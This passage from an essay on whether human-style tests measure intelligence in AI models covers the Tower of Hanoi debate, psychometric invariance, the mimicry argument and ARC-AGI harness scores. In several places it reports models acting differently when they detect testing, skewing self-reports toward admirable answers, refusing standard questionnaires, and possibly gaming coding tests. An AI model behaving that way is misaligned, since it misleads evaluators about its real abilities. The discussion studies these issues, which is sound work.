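Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that the experiments were at fault. (Lawsen credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing.) One complaint was that the answers were too long. To move a tower of $n$ discs, a player has to move the $n-1$ smaller discs out of the way, move the largest disc once, and then move the smaller ones back on top of it. If $M(n)$ is the smallest number of moves, then

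$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1$$

One disc takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7, and $n$ discs take $2^n - 1$, so each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the answer. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Lawsen estimated that each move takes about 10 of them.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
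| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

Shojaee and colleagues allowed 64,000 tokens. On these figures, no model could have listed the solution for 13 or more discs, however well it reasoned. They removed the results for towers of more than 12 discs in a revised version of their paper.

But the models had already begun to fail at seven or eight discs, when the answer needs less than a twentieth of the available space. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models chose to stop early. One model did write that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early would explain an unfinished list of moves, but it can't be the main explanation for the failures, because the models usually made an illegal move long before the end. With eight discs, the first mistake came at around move 40 of 255.

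In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether long answers were the problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They began to struggle at four discs and often repeated cycles of legal moves without making progress.

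Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs. They nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This shows that a model can produce the method, but not that it worked the method out, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks. Shojaee and colleagues add that a teacher who wants to know whether students understand integration doesn't let them use software that integrates. That is a fair reason to forbid programs, but a teacher interested in understanding also wouldn't make students do 255 steps in a row and give them no marks if they made one slip.

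### The impossible crossings

Lawsen's complaint about River Crossing was much stronger. With a three-person boat, the puzzle can be solved with up to five pairs of actors and agents, but not with six or more. The original experiments used that boat for larger groups too, so a model that correctly said the puzzle was impossible would have scored zero. Like failures on the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, these failures gave no information about ability.

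Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs but replied that their conclusion still held, since most of their models had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 crossings. This is a good defence of their claims about those models, but not of claims about reasoning models in general. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs and a two-person boat. It also solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a four-person boat.

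The puzzle with 100 pairs is much easier than it sounds. Once the boat holds four people, there are many ways to get everyone across, and a longer solution doesn't need much more care. The model had the most trouble with five pairs and a three-person boat, a puzzle with very few solutions. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, as Lawsen had also argued. It is even less useful for comparing different puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues agree that they can't rank the puzzles this way.

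### Reasoning badly or making slips

Later researchers have mostly accepted that models fail on large Tower of Hanoi puzzles, but several disagree about why. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) distinguish planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). They argue that the models had the right plan, because they followed it correctly for many moves before making a mistake in execution.

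A small, constant error rate per step can make a model's performance appear to collapse as tasks get longer. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, it completes $t$ steps without a mistake with probability $p^t$. With the same 99 per cent accuracy on every move, it will solve the five-disc tower 73 per cent of the time, the eight-disc tower 8 per cent of the time, and the ten-disc tower about once in 30,000 attempts.

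To test execution without planning or outside knowledge, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number beside it. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Among models that answered without writing out their thinking, nearly all got the first step right, but even the best was wrong more than half the time within 15 turns. GPT-5, which did write out its thinking, could manage over 2,100 steps, while the next best model managed 432.

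The experiment also showed that $p^t$ is too simple. Models without written thinking were more likely to make a mistake when the conversation already contained some, including false totals that the researchers had planted.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that a different formula fitted the failures well. They suppose that a model pays slightly too much attention to irrelevant parts of a long text, and that these small errors add up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong answer. The formula has two adjustable numbers: $r$, a rate of noise, and $q$, roughly the number of ways in which an answer can plausibly go wrong. When $q$ is 2, it reduces to

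$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

where $a$ is the model's accuracy and $c$ is the length of the task. If $r$ is 1/10,000, accuracy is 98 per cent at length 50, 63 per cent at length 100, 22 per cent at length 200 and 6 per cent at length 400. So accuracy stays high for a while and then drops quickly, without any sudden change in how the model works.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, including a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi with scrambled labels, so that a memorised solution would be useless. They also gave the model a rule for choosing each move. To find the disc for move 12, for example, the model writes 12 in binary as 1100. The last 1 is third from the right, so the model moves the third-smallest disc. Accuracy still collapsed as the list of moves grew, following the curve that the formula predicts.

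Shojaee and colleagues had also found that supplying the method doesn't help, and took this as evidence of a deeper weakness in reasoning. Raju and Netrapalli take it as evidence that reasoning wasn't the problem, since the rule leaves almost nothing to reason about. Their interpretation has more support, because they could also reduce the errors. When they had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each digit with its place in the number, it did better at long multiplication than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did without labels. Keeping track of the digits was an auxiliary demand, and the labels made it easier. However, the formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition unless the researchers made the model use one particular method.

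Another team got a much longer solution. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, by splitting the work among many separate calls to a model. The model can evidently make the individual moves, but the system's designers did the splitting, and a model that needs this help lacks an ability that a careful person with a pencil has. Whether that ability is part of reasoning depends on how reasoning is defined, but a firm that wants a model to check 2,000 invoices will care about slips under any definition.

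A fair comparison also needs scores from real people. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) discusses "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for judging animals or machines against an exaggerated idea of human ability. Few people could dictate 255 moves of the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake. Observers apply a double standard if they attribute a person's mistake to tiredness but a model's to an inability to reason.

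### Measurement invariance

Suppose a psychologist reads out 20 words and asks people to repeat them an hour later. One woman writes them in a notebook and reads them back. She gets 20 out of 20, but her score doesn't measure her memory. The test itself works well for everyone else in the room.

Measurement invariance is the property that the test lacks here. A test has it if

$$P(\text{score} \mid \text{ability}, \text{group}) = P(\text{score} \mid \text{ability})$$

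A test is invariant across groups if knowing a test-taker's group does not help predict their score once their ability is known. The groups can still have different average scores. Ten-year-olds score higher than five-year-olds on an arithmetic test because they are better at arithmetic, which is not a fault in the test. Invariance fails when test-takers in different groups have the same ability but different expected scores.

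The table gives invented chances of remembering at least 15 of the 20 words.

| | Without a notebook | With a notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Good memory | 80% | 95% |
| Poor memory | 5% | 95% |

If the test were invariant, the two columns would be the same. Without a notebook, a high score is 16 times as likely from someone with a good memory as from someone with a poor one, so it is strong evidence of a good memory. A high score is equally likely from either person when they have a notebook (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it then provides no evidence about their memory.

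Nobody can fill in such a table for a real test, because nobody can observe the ability directly. Psychologists instead check whether the questions behave in the same way in both groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper that asks researchers to stop giving human tests to AI, describe the usual model:

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $X_i$ is the answer to question $i$, $\xi$ is the trait, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. The loading $\lambda_i$ is how much the answer changes with the trait, and $\alpha_i$ is the expected answer when the trait is zero. Suppose the question is how much the test-taker enjoys parties, and $\alpha_i$ is one point higher for language models than for people because models tend to agree with whatever they read. A person and a model with the same extraversion will then give answers that differ by one point on average.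 For this reason, researchers need to establish a strong form of invariance before comparing the averages of two groups, as *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) explains.

The trait being tested may not exist in one of the groups. Sühr and colleagues imagine strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot's arm. Nobody would conclude from a reading of zero that the robot was dead.

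### False beliefs

In a typical false-belief task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne moves the marble to a box. A child has to say where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, but the child has to keep Sally's belief separate from what he knows to give that answer for the right reason. He also has to follow the story, remember it and understand the question, so a young child could fail for reasons that have little to do with understanding other people's beliefs.

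After Trott's early results with GPT-3, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that a later GPT model solved most of the false-belief tasks he gave it. He suggested that training on language might have produced something like theory of mind. In one task, a girl finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model correctly predicted that she would expect chocolate. Another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, then made the bag transparent. The model still predicted that she would expect chocolate, even though she could now see the popcorn.

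These results are old, but they show why the standard task doesn't measure the same thing in children and language models. Few four-year-olds have read about Sally and Anne, whereas a model's training data probably includes the story many times, along with articles explaining the answer. A child who doesn't understand false beliefs will usually say "the box", but a model that doesn't understand them might still give the correct answer, "the basket", by repeating the story. The correct answer is therefore weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a child.

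Trott suggests, more cautiously, that a model's score on a comprehension task shows how far the statistical patterns of language are enough to solve it, at least for models trained only on text. This makes the score useful even to someone who is sure the model understands nothing, because people also hear a great deal of language and might be using the same patterns.

A base model, which has learned to continue text but not to answer questions, may fail a false-belief test because it cannot reply in the required format. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Kouwenhoven and colleagues to support the claim that such a model can still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to different endings. For example, if the story stops at "Sally looks for her marble in the", a researcher can compare the probabilities of "basket" and "box".

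This removes an auxiliary demand, but it could also make the test too easy. The model might prefer "basket" only because the story mentions Sally and the basket in the same sentence. To find out, the researcher can write a second story in which Sally watches Anne move the marble. If the model's preference switches to "box", that association can't explain the switch.

### Personality questionnaires

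Researchers have also given models the questionnaires that psychologists use to measure personality, and some have reported that the models' scores resemble people's. Sühr and colleagues show that a model can get such scores without responding to what the statements say. Many questionnaires include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", with answers from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). The scorer reverses the second answer, so that a 4 becomes a 2. A model that answers 4 to both, whatever they say, therefore averages 3. In one large sample of people, the average scores on the main personality traits lay between 2.89 and 3.66, so the model's score would look normal.

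Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) examined the pattern of answers rather than the averages in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*. They gave a 60-question personality test to 365 people and about 400 times to each of three GPT models. People's answers to questions about the same trait mostly went together. For example, people who liked making the first move at parties also tended to like making friends. Answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 grouped in ways that didn't match the traits. The third model gave the same answer every time to some questions, so its answers couldn't be analysed this way. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) had also reported that the links between questions and traits differ between models and people.

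This is good evidence against comparing the average scores of models and people, but weaker evidence that models have no stable traits. The pattern in the human answers comes from differences between 365 individuals, while the variation in GPT-4's answers comes from asking one model repeatedly with some randomness. If a psychologist gave one man the questionnaire 400 times, his answers would probably not show the usual pattern either, even though he has a personality. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether to treat a model as a population or as an individual.

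Later research has found further problems. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) collects several of them:

- The major models refuse to answer nearly 30 per cent of the time on standard human questionnaires.
- Translating a question can change the score by 5 to 20 per cent.
- As models answer more questions, their answers can shift by up to 1.2 standard deviations towards whatever sounds most admirable. The shift is larger in more capable models, apparently because they detect that someone is assessing them.

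Job applicants also do the last of these, so it is a flaw in the questionnaire and doesn't show that models have nothing to measure.

### Exams and the AGI score

Tests of ability have the same problem. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points out that an IQ test or a bar exam assumes that the candidate hasn't memorised large parts of the internet. It adds that people who have one skill often have similar ones, while a model can be excellent at one problem and hopeless at another much like it.

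Examiners of people rely heavily on candidates having ordinary abilities that the exam doesn't test. A bar exam doesn't check whether candidates can remember on Friday what a client told them on Monday, because practically everyone can. An employer can take such abilities for granted in a person who passes, but somebody still needs to check them in a model that passes.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, Hendrycks and colleagues used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from the results of many human ability tests, and which divides intelligence into broad abilities such as reasoning, memory and perception. They adapted human tests to cover ten of these abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the total score.

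*A Definition of AGI* reports scores of 27 per cent for GPT-4, from 2023, and 57 per cent for GPT-5, from 2025. GPT-4 scored zero in four domains, while GPT-5 scored zero in one and got full marks in two others. The researchers say that the most serious weakness is storing long-term memories. The project's website gave no later scores in August 2026, when GPT-5 was a year old, so 57 per cent is a poor guide to current models.

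This approach has two advantages over a bar exam. It tests separately the abilities that examiners take for granted in people, and it clearly specifies whom the machine has to match. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) singles out the second as a strength, but notes that the definition leaves unclear whether a system has to do these things on its own initiative or only when asked.

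The total is harder to interpret than the ten separate scores. A model with full marks in nine domains and none in long-term memory would score 90 per cent, but it might be useless as an employee because it would have to learn the job again every day. So GPT-5's score of 57 per cent doesn't mean that it was 57 per cent of the way to AGI, or that it could do 57 per cent of what people do.

Using human tests on models also raises the question of invariance again, because the Cattell-Horn-Carroll domains describe how abilities vary among people. In models, the same tests might group differently, as the personality questions did, and a score for "reasoning" might then reflect something else. Developers can also give a model software that saves notes from one conversation and retrieves them in the next, like the notebook discussed earlier. Using these notes looks like cheating on a memory test,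 but we would value the same habit in a secretary. The tester has to decide whether to test the model alone or with its notes.

### Dropping a test when machines pass it

Critics who say that human tests don't work for machines can easily be accused of special pleading. Few people objected to using the false-belief task on models while models were failing it, and some objected only when models began to pass. People have changed their standards for intelligence in this way before.

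Millière and Rathkopf call the wider problem anthropocentric bias. It includes both auxiliary oversight and dismissing an ability because a machine doesn't exercise it in a human way. Someone who has watched a model solve many kinds of new problems, and then says it isn't reasoning because people reason differently, needs to explain why the difference matters. *Agentic Large Language Models* discusses this bias alongside its opposite, anthropomorphism, which is reading human traits into a machine too readily.

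The timing of an objection doesn't show that it is wrong, though. People often discover a fault in a test only when something passes in an unexpected way. For example, people began to worry that a questioner's head movements could give away the answer only after a horse seemed to do arithmetic.

A better check on special pleading is whether critics apply the objection to failures as well. If the false-belief task doesn't measure the same thing in models as in children, GPT-3's errors on it were no better as evidence than a later model's successes. Someone who dismisses a model's exam results because exams are for people can't then cite GPT-5's 57 per cent as proof that it falls short. Some faults, however, affect only one kind of result. If a model has seen the answers beforehand, a pass is less impressive but a failure looks worse. The impossible river crossings could produce only failures,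 so any successes on the solvable ones still counted.

Critics should also design experiments that could prove them wrong. Sühr and colleagues borrow a phrase from Paul Meehl, who wanted researchers to put their theories in "grave danger". Ullman did this when he made the bag transparent, because the model might have answered correctly. People who excuse a model's failures should do the same. Lawsen's explanation of the Tower of Hanoi results implied that models would do much better if they could answer in short stages. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro answer this way, and it still failed.

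## Tests that systems are built to pass

Tomer Ullman's transparent bag of popcorn was a good test partly because nobody had prepared the model for it. Now that his example is public, a developer could train a model on thousands of stories about transparent containers until it answered them all correctly. The model might learn what people can and can't see, or it might only learn the right answer for transparent containers. It would pass either way, so a pass would be weaker evidence of understanding than it would have been in 2023.

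The earlier example of Bayes' rule shows roughly how much weaker a pass becomes as evidence of ability. In that example, 100 of 1,000 systems had an ability, and the test passed 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. Suppose developers then train their systems for the test, and 80 per cent of the systems without the ability pass it too.

| | Before developers train for the test | Afterwards |
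|---|---|---|
| Systems with the ability that pass | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Systems without it that pass | 45 of 900 | 720 of 900 |
| Odds of the ability after a pass | 2 to 1 | 1 to 8 |
| Odds of the ability after a failure | about 1 to 86 | 1 to 18 |

The likelihood ratio of a pass falls from 18 to 1.125, so a pass hardly changes the original odds of 1 to 9. A failure also becomes less informative.

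A system can pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure, even if nothing is wrong with the questions. BERT's shortcut depended on the word "not", and Niven and Kao could remove it by writing better items. But suppose a developer makes 31 versions of a program, none of which has the ability, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing a good test. The chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{31}$, or about 80 per cent. If the developer releases a version that passed and deletes the others, customers see only the pass. They could check the result with a second test, which the program would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing.

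Training is a more powerful kind of selection. It changes a model in many small steps that tend to raise its score, so a pass results from something more stable than luck. Because the model will probably also pass a second test of the same kind, the tester needs a different kind.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is roughly that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. *Transcendence* (Kaas, 2023) illustrates it with a messy bedroom. The amount of clothing on the floor is a decent measure of how tidy the room is, but someone who cared only about the measure could glue the clothes to the walls and ceiling.

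Kaas argues that the Turing test is a clear case of the law. Researchers want to build an intelligent machine, and passing the test is only one sign that they have succeeded. If they aim to pass the test, they may find shortcuts. ELIZA played a psychotherapist, who can reasonably answer most remarks with a question. PARRY, a 1970s program, played a paranoid man, whose odd replies seemed to be part of his condition. Kaas says that a serious interrogator would soon have caught both. In a more recent example, the persona in Jones and Bergen's experiment doubled GPT-4.5's success rate by changing the model's manner.

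The law has exceptions. Weightlifters train for years to lift more in competitions, but competitions still measure strength well because nobody has found a way to lift 200 kilograms without being strong. Making a measure a target spoils it when the score is easier to get without the ability than with it. This makes Kaas's bedroom a slightly odd example, since gluing clothes to the ceiling takes longer than putting them away.

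Kaas wants to keep the Turing test. He thinks long conversations on many topics can be good evidence of conversational intelligence, but that anyone who claims a machine thinks like a human should want other tests too.

### Tests that the designers didn't foresee

Stuart Armstrong's post *The flawed Turing test* describes a school inspector who questions a class of 14-year-olds about the French Revolution and prime numbers, then asks them to play some Mozart. They do very well. The inspector then learns that the principal had guessed what the inspector would ask, and that the school had taught nothing but 18th-century France, number theory and Mozart's operas for three years. The children do know these subjects, but the inspector would be wrong to conclude that they are well educated in general.

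Armstrong also imagines a program built to track rats across a city. Someone gives it a Turing test on a whim, and it passes. Nobody designed it to chat, so it is unlikely to have a special trick for doing so, and Armstrong would conclude that it was very probably intelligent. He would not conclude this about a program designed for the test, even if it gave the same answers.

He expected the first programs that passed to be good only at conversation, and to produce plans that sounded sensible but didn't work. He was wrong, because the models that now do well in Turing's game can also write working software. But developers train them to write software as well as to converse, so they aren't much like the rat tracker either.

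Armstrong recommends that testers use a variety of tests, keep them secret, change the conditions without warning, add requirements and "be unfair". One commenter replied that Turing's game already prevents preparation because the interrogator can ask anything, but conceded that interrogators tend to ask about childhood and family, so programmers can write a convincing life story in advance.

Another commenter called Armstrong's approach a "Turing Test of the gaps", because testers could move on to music when machines learned to chat, and then to calculus when machines learned music. Somebody answered that the tester should give calculus to the chat program and music to the calculus program. This is a good answer, because the tester follows the same rule even as the tasks change, which is to choose a task the program wasn't built for. That rule is much harder to follow when developers train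 a single model on chat, calculus and music.

A surprise can also be unfair. One commenter pointed out that a mute person taken off the street and told to download voice software would probably fail. Testers therefore need to give people the same surprises.

### The mimicry argument

Armstrong's school prepared for a particular inspector, but language models learn to produce humanlike text from the start of training, whatever test they later face. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, argue that this makes humanlike behaviour a poor guide to whether a machine is conscious.

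They begin with mimicry in nature. In the standard example, viceroy butterflies look like monarchs, which are toxic, so birds leave both alone. One thing mimics another, on their definition, when all of these are true:

- The original has an outward sign that normally indicates some further feature. A monarch's wing pattern indicates that it is toxic.
- The mimic has a similar sign.
- An audience treats the sign in the original as indicating the feature, as birds do.
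- The mimic has the sign mainly because of how the audience responds to the resemblance, and not because the mimic has the feature.

A mimic doesn't have to fool anyone. A parrot mimics speech even though its owner knows that a bird is talking. A mimic can also have the feature itself, since a viceroy butterfly might be toxic to some birds. Copying isn't always mimicry. Someone who follows a friend's route across stepping stones to keep their feet dry is copying the friend, but not for an audience.

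The argument runs:

1. If something is a mimic, its outward sign is not normally enough to justify inferring the further feature.
2. Many AI systems, including today's language models, mimic the outward signs of consciousness.
3. So those signs are not enough to justify inferring that these systems are conscious, although they would be in a person.

Schwitzgebel and Pober would presume that an alien who stepped out of a spaceship and greeted them was conscious. They would not presume this about a robot that gave the same greeting if its makers had designed it to resemble people. *Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) objects that if a mimic responds just as a person would, anyone who treats it differently must be relying on metaphysics. But they could be relying on the mimic's history, which is ordinary evidence, as in Tim Maudlin's example of the imitation fruit.

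The argument also applies to intelligence, but more to how a system sounds than to what it can do. People who understand a subject tend to write about it fluently and confidently. A model that learns to imitate their writing will probably do the same whether or not it understands the subject, so its fluency and confidence are weak evidence that it does. The argument applies less to solving problems, because someone can check the solution. If a program gives the product of two large numbers, imitating the way mathematicians write won't make the answer correct. The argument is stronger for consciousness because there is no comparable check.

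In an example about knowledge, Schwitzgebel and Pober explain that ChatGPT gives Sacramento as the capital of California because of the text it learned from. If people had written something else, a model trained only on text would have given a different answer, even if the capital were the same. The same is true of a Norwegian schoolgirl who has only read about California. She would answer Fresno if that were the capital named in all her books. So the fact that a model learned from text doesn't by itself show that it lacks knowledge.

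Today's models are not pure mimics, since developers also reward them for correct answers. The mimicry argument does not apply to a model when it earns rewards for programs that run, because it is not imitating anyone at that point. But its developers are still selecting it for passing tests, so Goodhart's law can still apply, and the model may learn to satisfy the tests without writing good programs.

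### The reply that nothing is missing

In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro argues that people have often used the word "imitation" to avoid crediting intelligence they didn't expect. Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston, wrote accomplished poetry in her teens. Printers refused to believe it was hers, so in 1772 eighteen prominent men questioned her about the classics and confirmed that she had written it. Thomas Jefferson still denied that she was a poet. Gilestro stresses that the wrong done to Wheatley is in no way comparable to anything in the debate about AI, and that only the reasoning is similar.

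The printers' doubt, however prejudiced, was about a fact that an examination could settle. No poem that Wheatley wrote could have changed Jefferson's mind. Gilestro calls this kind of reasoning the mimicry trap. Someone decides beforehand that a thing can't have an ability, sees it do what would normally count as evidence of the ability, and reinterprets whatever it does as imitation. Gilestro's argument against this runs:

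1. To say that a system only mimics intelligence is to say that it lacks some property that real intelligence has.
2. If the system shows every functional sign of intelligence, then having or lacking this property makes no difference to what anyone observes.
3. A property that makes no difference to any observation explains nothing.
4. So nobody has a reason to say that such a system only mimics intelligence.

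This is a strong reply to Maudlin's claim that no output could be good enough, but it doesn't answer the worry about selection, because what a coached system lacks would make an observable difference. The inspector would notice what Armstrong's pupils lack by asking them about Spain. The second premise is about a system that shows *every* functional sign, but a test samples only some of them, and training for the test can make that sample misleading.

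Gilestro accepts that a system's history is evidence. He imagines that an existing language model had turned up in an alien probe, with the same behaviour and internal workings but no known history. He thinks many people would consider it more likely to be intelligent than they do now, and that this wouldn't be obviously inconsistent. He asks only how much weight its history should have once there is plenty of other evidence. Schwitzgebel and Pober think that mimicry leaves the question open and that other evidence could answer it, so they and Gilestro disagree less than their papers' titles suggest.

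Training something to imitate an ability may also give it the ability. Children learn long division partly by copying what the teacher writes, and can later divide numbers the teacher never used. Gilestro points out, in an earlier version of his paper, that nobody discounts an expert's knowledge because she got it from books. Schwitzgebel and Pober agree that imitation can have this effect if the audience is demanding enough. They say the obvious way to behave for years as if one had a long-term memory is to have one. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) also considers the possibility that a machine's mimicry depends on mechanisms equivalent to those in human brains.

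Changing the numbers in a problem, such as the one about Tom's pencils, can show whether a child has only memorised the answer. She gives stronger evidence of understanding if she uses division unprompted, for instance to split the cost of a pizza. Testers can check a model in a similar way by giving it tasks that are less and less like the ones its developers trained it on. If its performance drops sharply just beyond those tasks, it probably learned only how to pass the test. A slow decline probably means that it learned something more general. However, research cited by Gilestro found that models sometimes recognise that someone is testing them, so they may behave differently in use.

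### The ARC puzzles

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet distinguished skill at a task from how efficiently a system learns new skills. If two people play chess equally well, but one reached that standard after 50 games and the other after 5,000, the first learned much more efficiently. Chollet thinks intelligence is this kind of efficiency. Developers can give a machine almost any skill with enough practice, so high skill may reflect only the amount of practice.

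François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to make practice less useful. In the first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help much. But Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that by July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored over 90 per cent on both versions.

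The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It is a set of simple video games with no instructions, so the player has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no preparation solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored under 1 per cent.

Scores depend on how many actions the player takes. If a person needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the machine needs $a$, the machine's score for that level is

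$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

A machine that takes 40 actions where a person takes 20 scores 25 per cent. That person is the second-best of ten first-time players, so most people would probably score below 100 per cent. Later levels count for more.

The scores also depend heavily on the harness, the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and number of attempts. In the table, the March and July scores come from The Decoder and Alberto. NVIDIA (2026) reported the August score for its own agent system. The September scores are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

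| 2026 | Model | Harness | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | ARC Prize's official one | 0.37% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's official one | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize's official one | 30.2% |
| August | Claude Opus 5 | NVIDIA's | 100% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's Standard harness | 62.7% |
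| September | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's harness for OpenAI's own features | 99.9% |

The two July scores for GPT-5.6 Sol came from running the same model in different harnesses. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action, whereas OpenAI's kept it and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels.

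A harness can also contain the solution. In an experiment with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game with a specially built harness and zero on an unfamiliar game. The people who built the harness had evidently supplied much of the solution. Under Chollet's rule, a harness is unfair if it was made for the benchmark or includes knowledge of the benchmark's format, but general settings that any customer can use are acceptable. The importance of NVIDIA's 100 per cent score depends on how much its engineers knew about the games when they built their system.

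### What GPT-6 Astra's scores measured

Astra could have scored 62.7 per cent by finishing every level but using about 26 per cent more actions each time than the person in the formula, or by matching that person on some levels and failing the others, so the score isn't the share of games it solved. The score of 99.9 per cent is much less ambiguous, because a system can only get it by finishing practically every level about as efficiently as a good human player.

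ARC Prize published both scores on the same day, so the difference between them doesn't reflect progress over time. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects, while the other harness uses OpenAI's own methods for managing a long task. The Standard score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, while the other score is a better guide to what Astra can do for customers, provided they get the same features.

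Neither score fully measures efficiency in Chollet's sense. The formula counts the actions a system takes during a game, but not its practice beforehand, so it would give the two chess players the same score. Keeping the test games private prevents a developer from training a system on those games, but not from inventing thousands of similar ones and training it on them. If OpenAI had trained Astra on such games, the score would show that Astra was skilled at working out unfamiliar video games, but not that it could learn other things with little practice. The formula also leaves out how much computing a system does between actions. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* therefore shows cost as well as performance, and Astra's run with the Standard harness cost \$26,000.

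Even on that assumption, the result would be impressive. A trick that worked on many games with different hidden rules would have to involve exploring, guessing the rules and correcting the guesses, which is most of what people mean by working out a game. Testers could find out whether Astra learns other things as quickly by teaching it something of a different kind, such as an invented language or an unfamiliar card game, and comparing it with people who had the same lessons.

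### Moving the goalposts

People often accuse AI sceptics of changing their standards whenever a machine meets them. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recalls that chess seemed to require thought until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and then became much less important in discussions of intelligence. When GPT-4.5 did well in Turing's game in 2025, the result barely made the news. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that when a machine acquires an ability, people downgrade that ability to something mechanical so they can keep real intelligence for themselves.

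Changing the standard was reasonable in the case of chess. People who play chess well can usually do many other things that take thought, so it was natural to expect the same of a machine. Deep Blue could only play chess, which showed that a machine could play well without general intelligence. But anyone who had predicted that a machine would never beat the world champion was still wrong.

Gilestro proposes three conditions for a fair standard. Someone must be able to carry out the test, the same result must count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal, and the critic must choose the standard in advance and agree to accept the outcome. The last condition is too strict if it rules out every later objection, because nobody can foresee all the ways to pass a test. Pfungst was right to question Hans's arithmetic after the horse had given many correct answers, but he also did experiments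 that could have vindicated Hans. A critic who calls a result imitation but can't suggest any experiment that might show otherwise is only refusing to accept the result.

ARC Prize has replaced its own test twice. This isn't evasive in itself, provided that earlier results still count, as they do when a school sets a harder exam. ARC Prize would be evasive if it presented ARC-AGI-2 as a measure of the ability to solve new problems and then said that success on it had never meant anything. It does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, which is consistent with Chollet's view that a generally intelligent system *shouldn't need* help designed for a particular task, though meeting that requirement might not be enough. Chollet accepted general-purpose settings in July, so he can't fairly dismiss Astra's 99.9 per cent just because OpenAI designed the features behind it. He would need to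 show that OpenAI had made them for the benchmark or that ordinary customers couldn't use them.

The choice of standard can also have financial consequences. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI revised an agreement under which some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depend on whether OpenAI has reached AGI. If OpenAI says it has, a panel of experts must verify the claim. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so the panel will need to decide which work to test, which people to compare the system with and how much help it may have. If the panel decides this after seeing the system's results, the losing company could say the experts chose the test to get the answer they wanted.

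## Whether looking inside a system closes the gap

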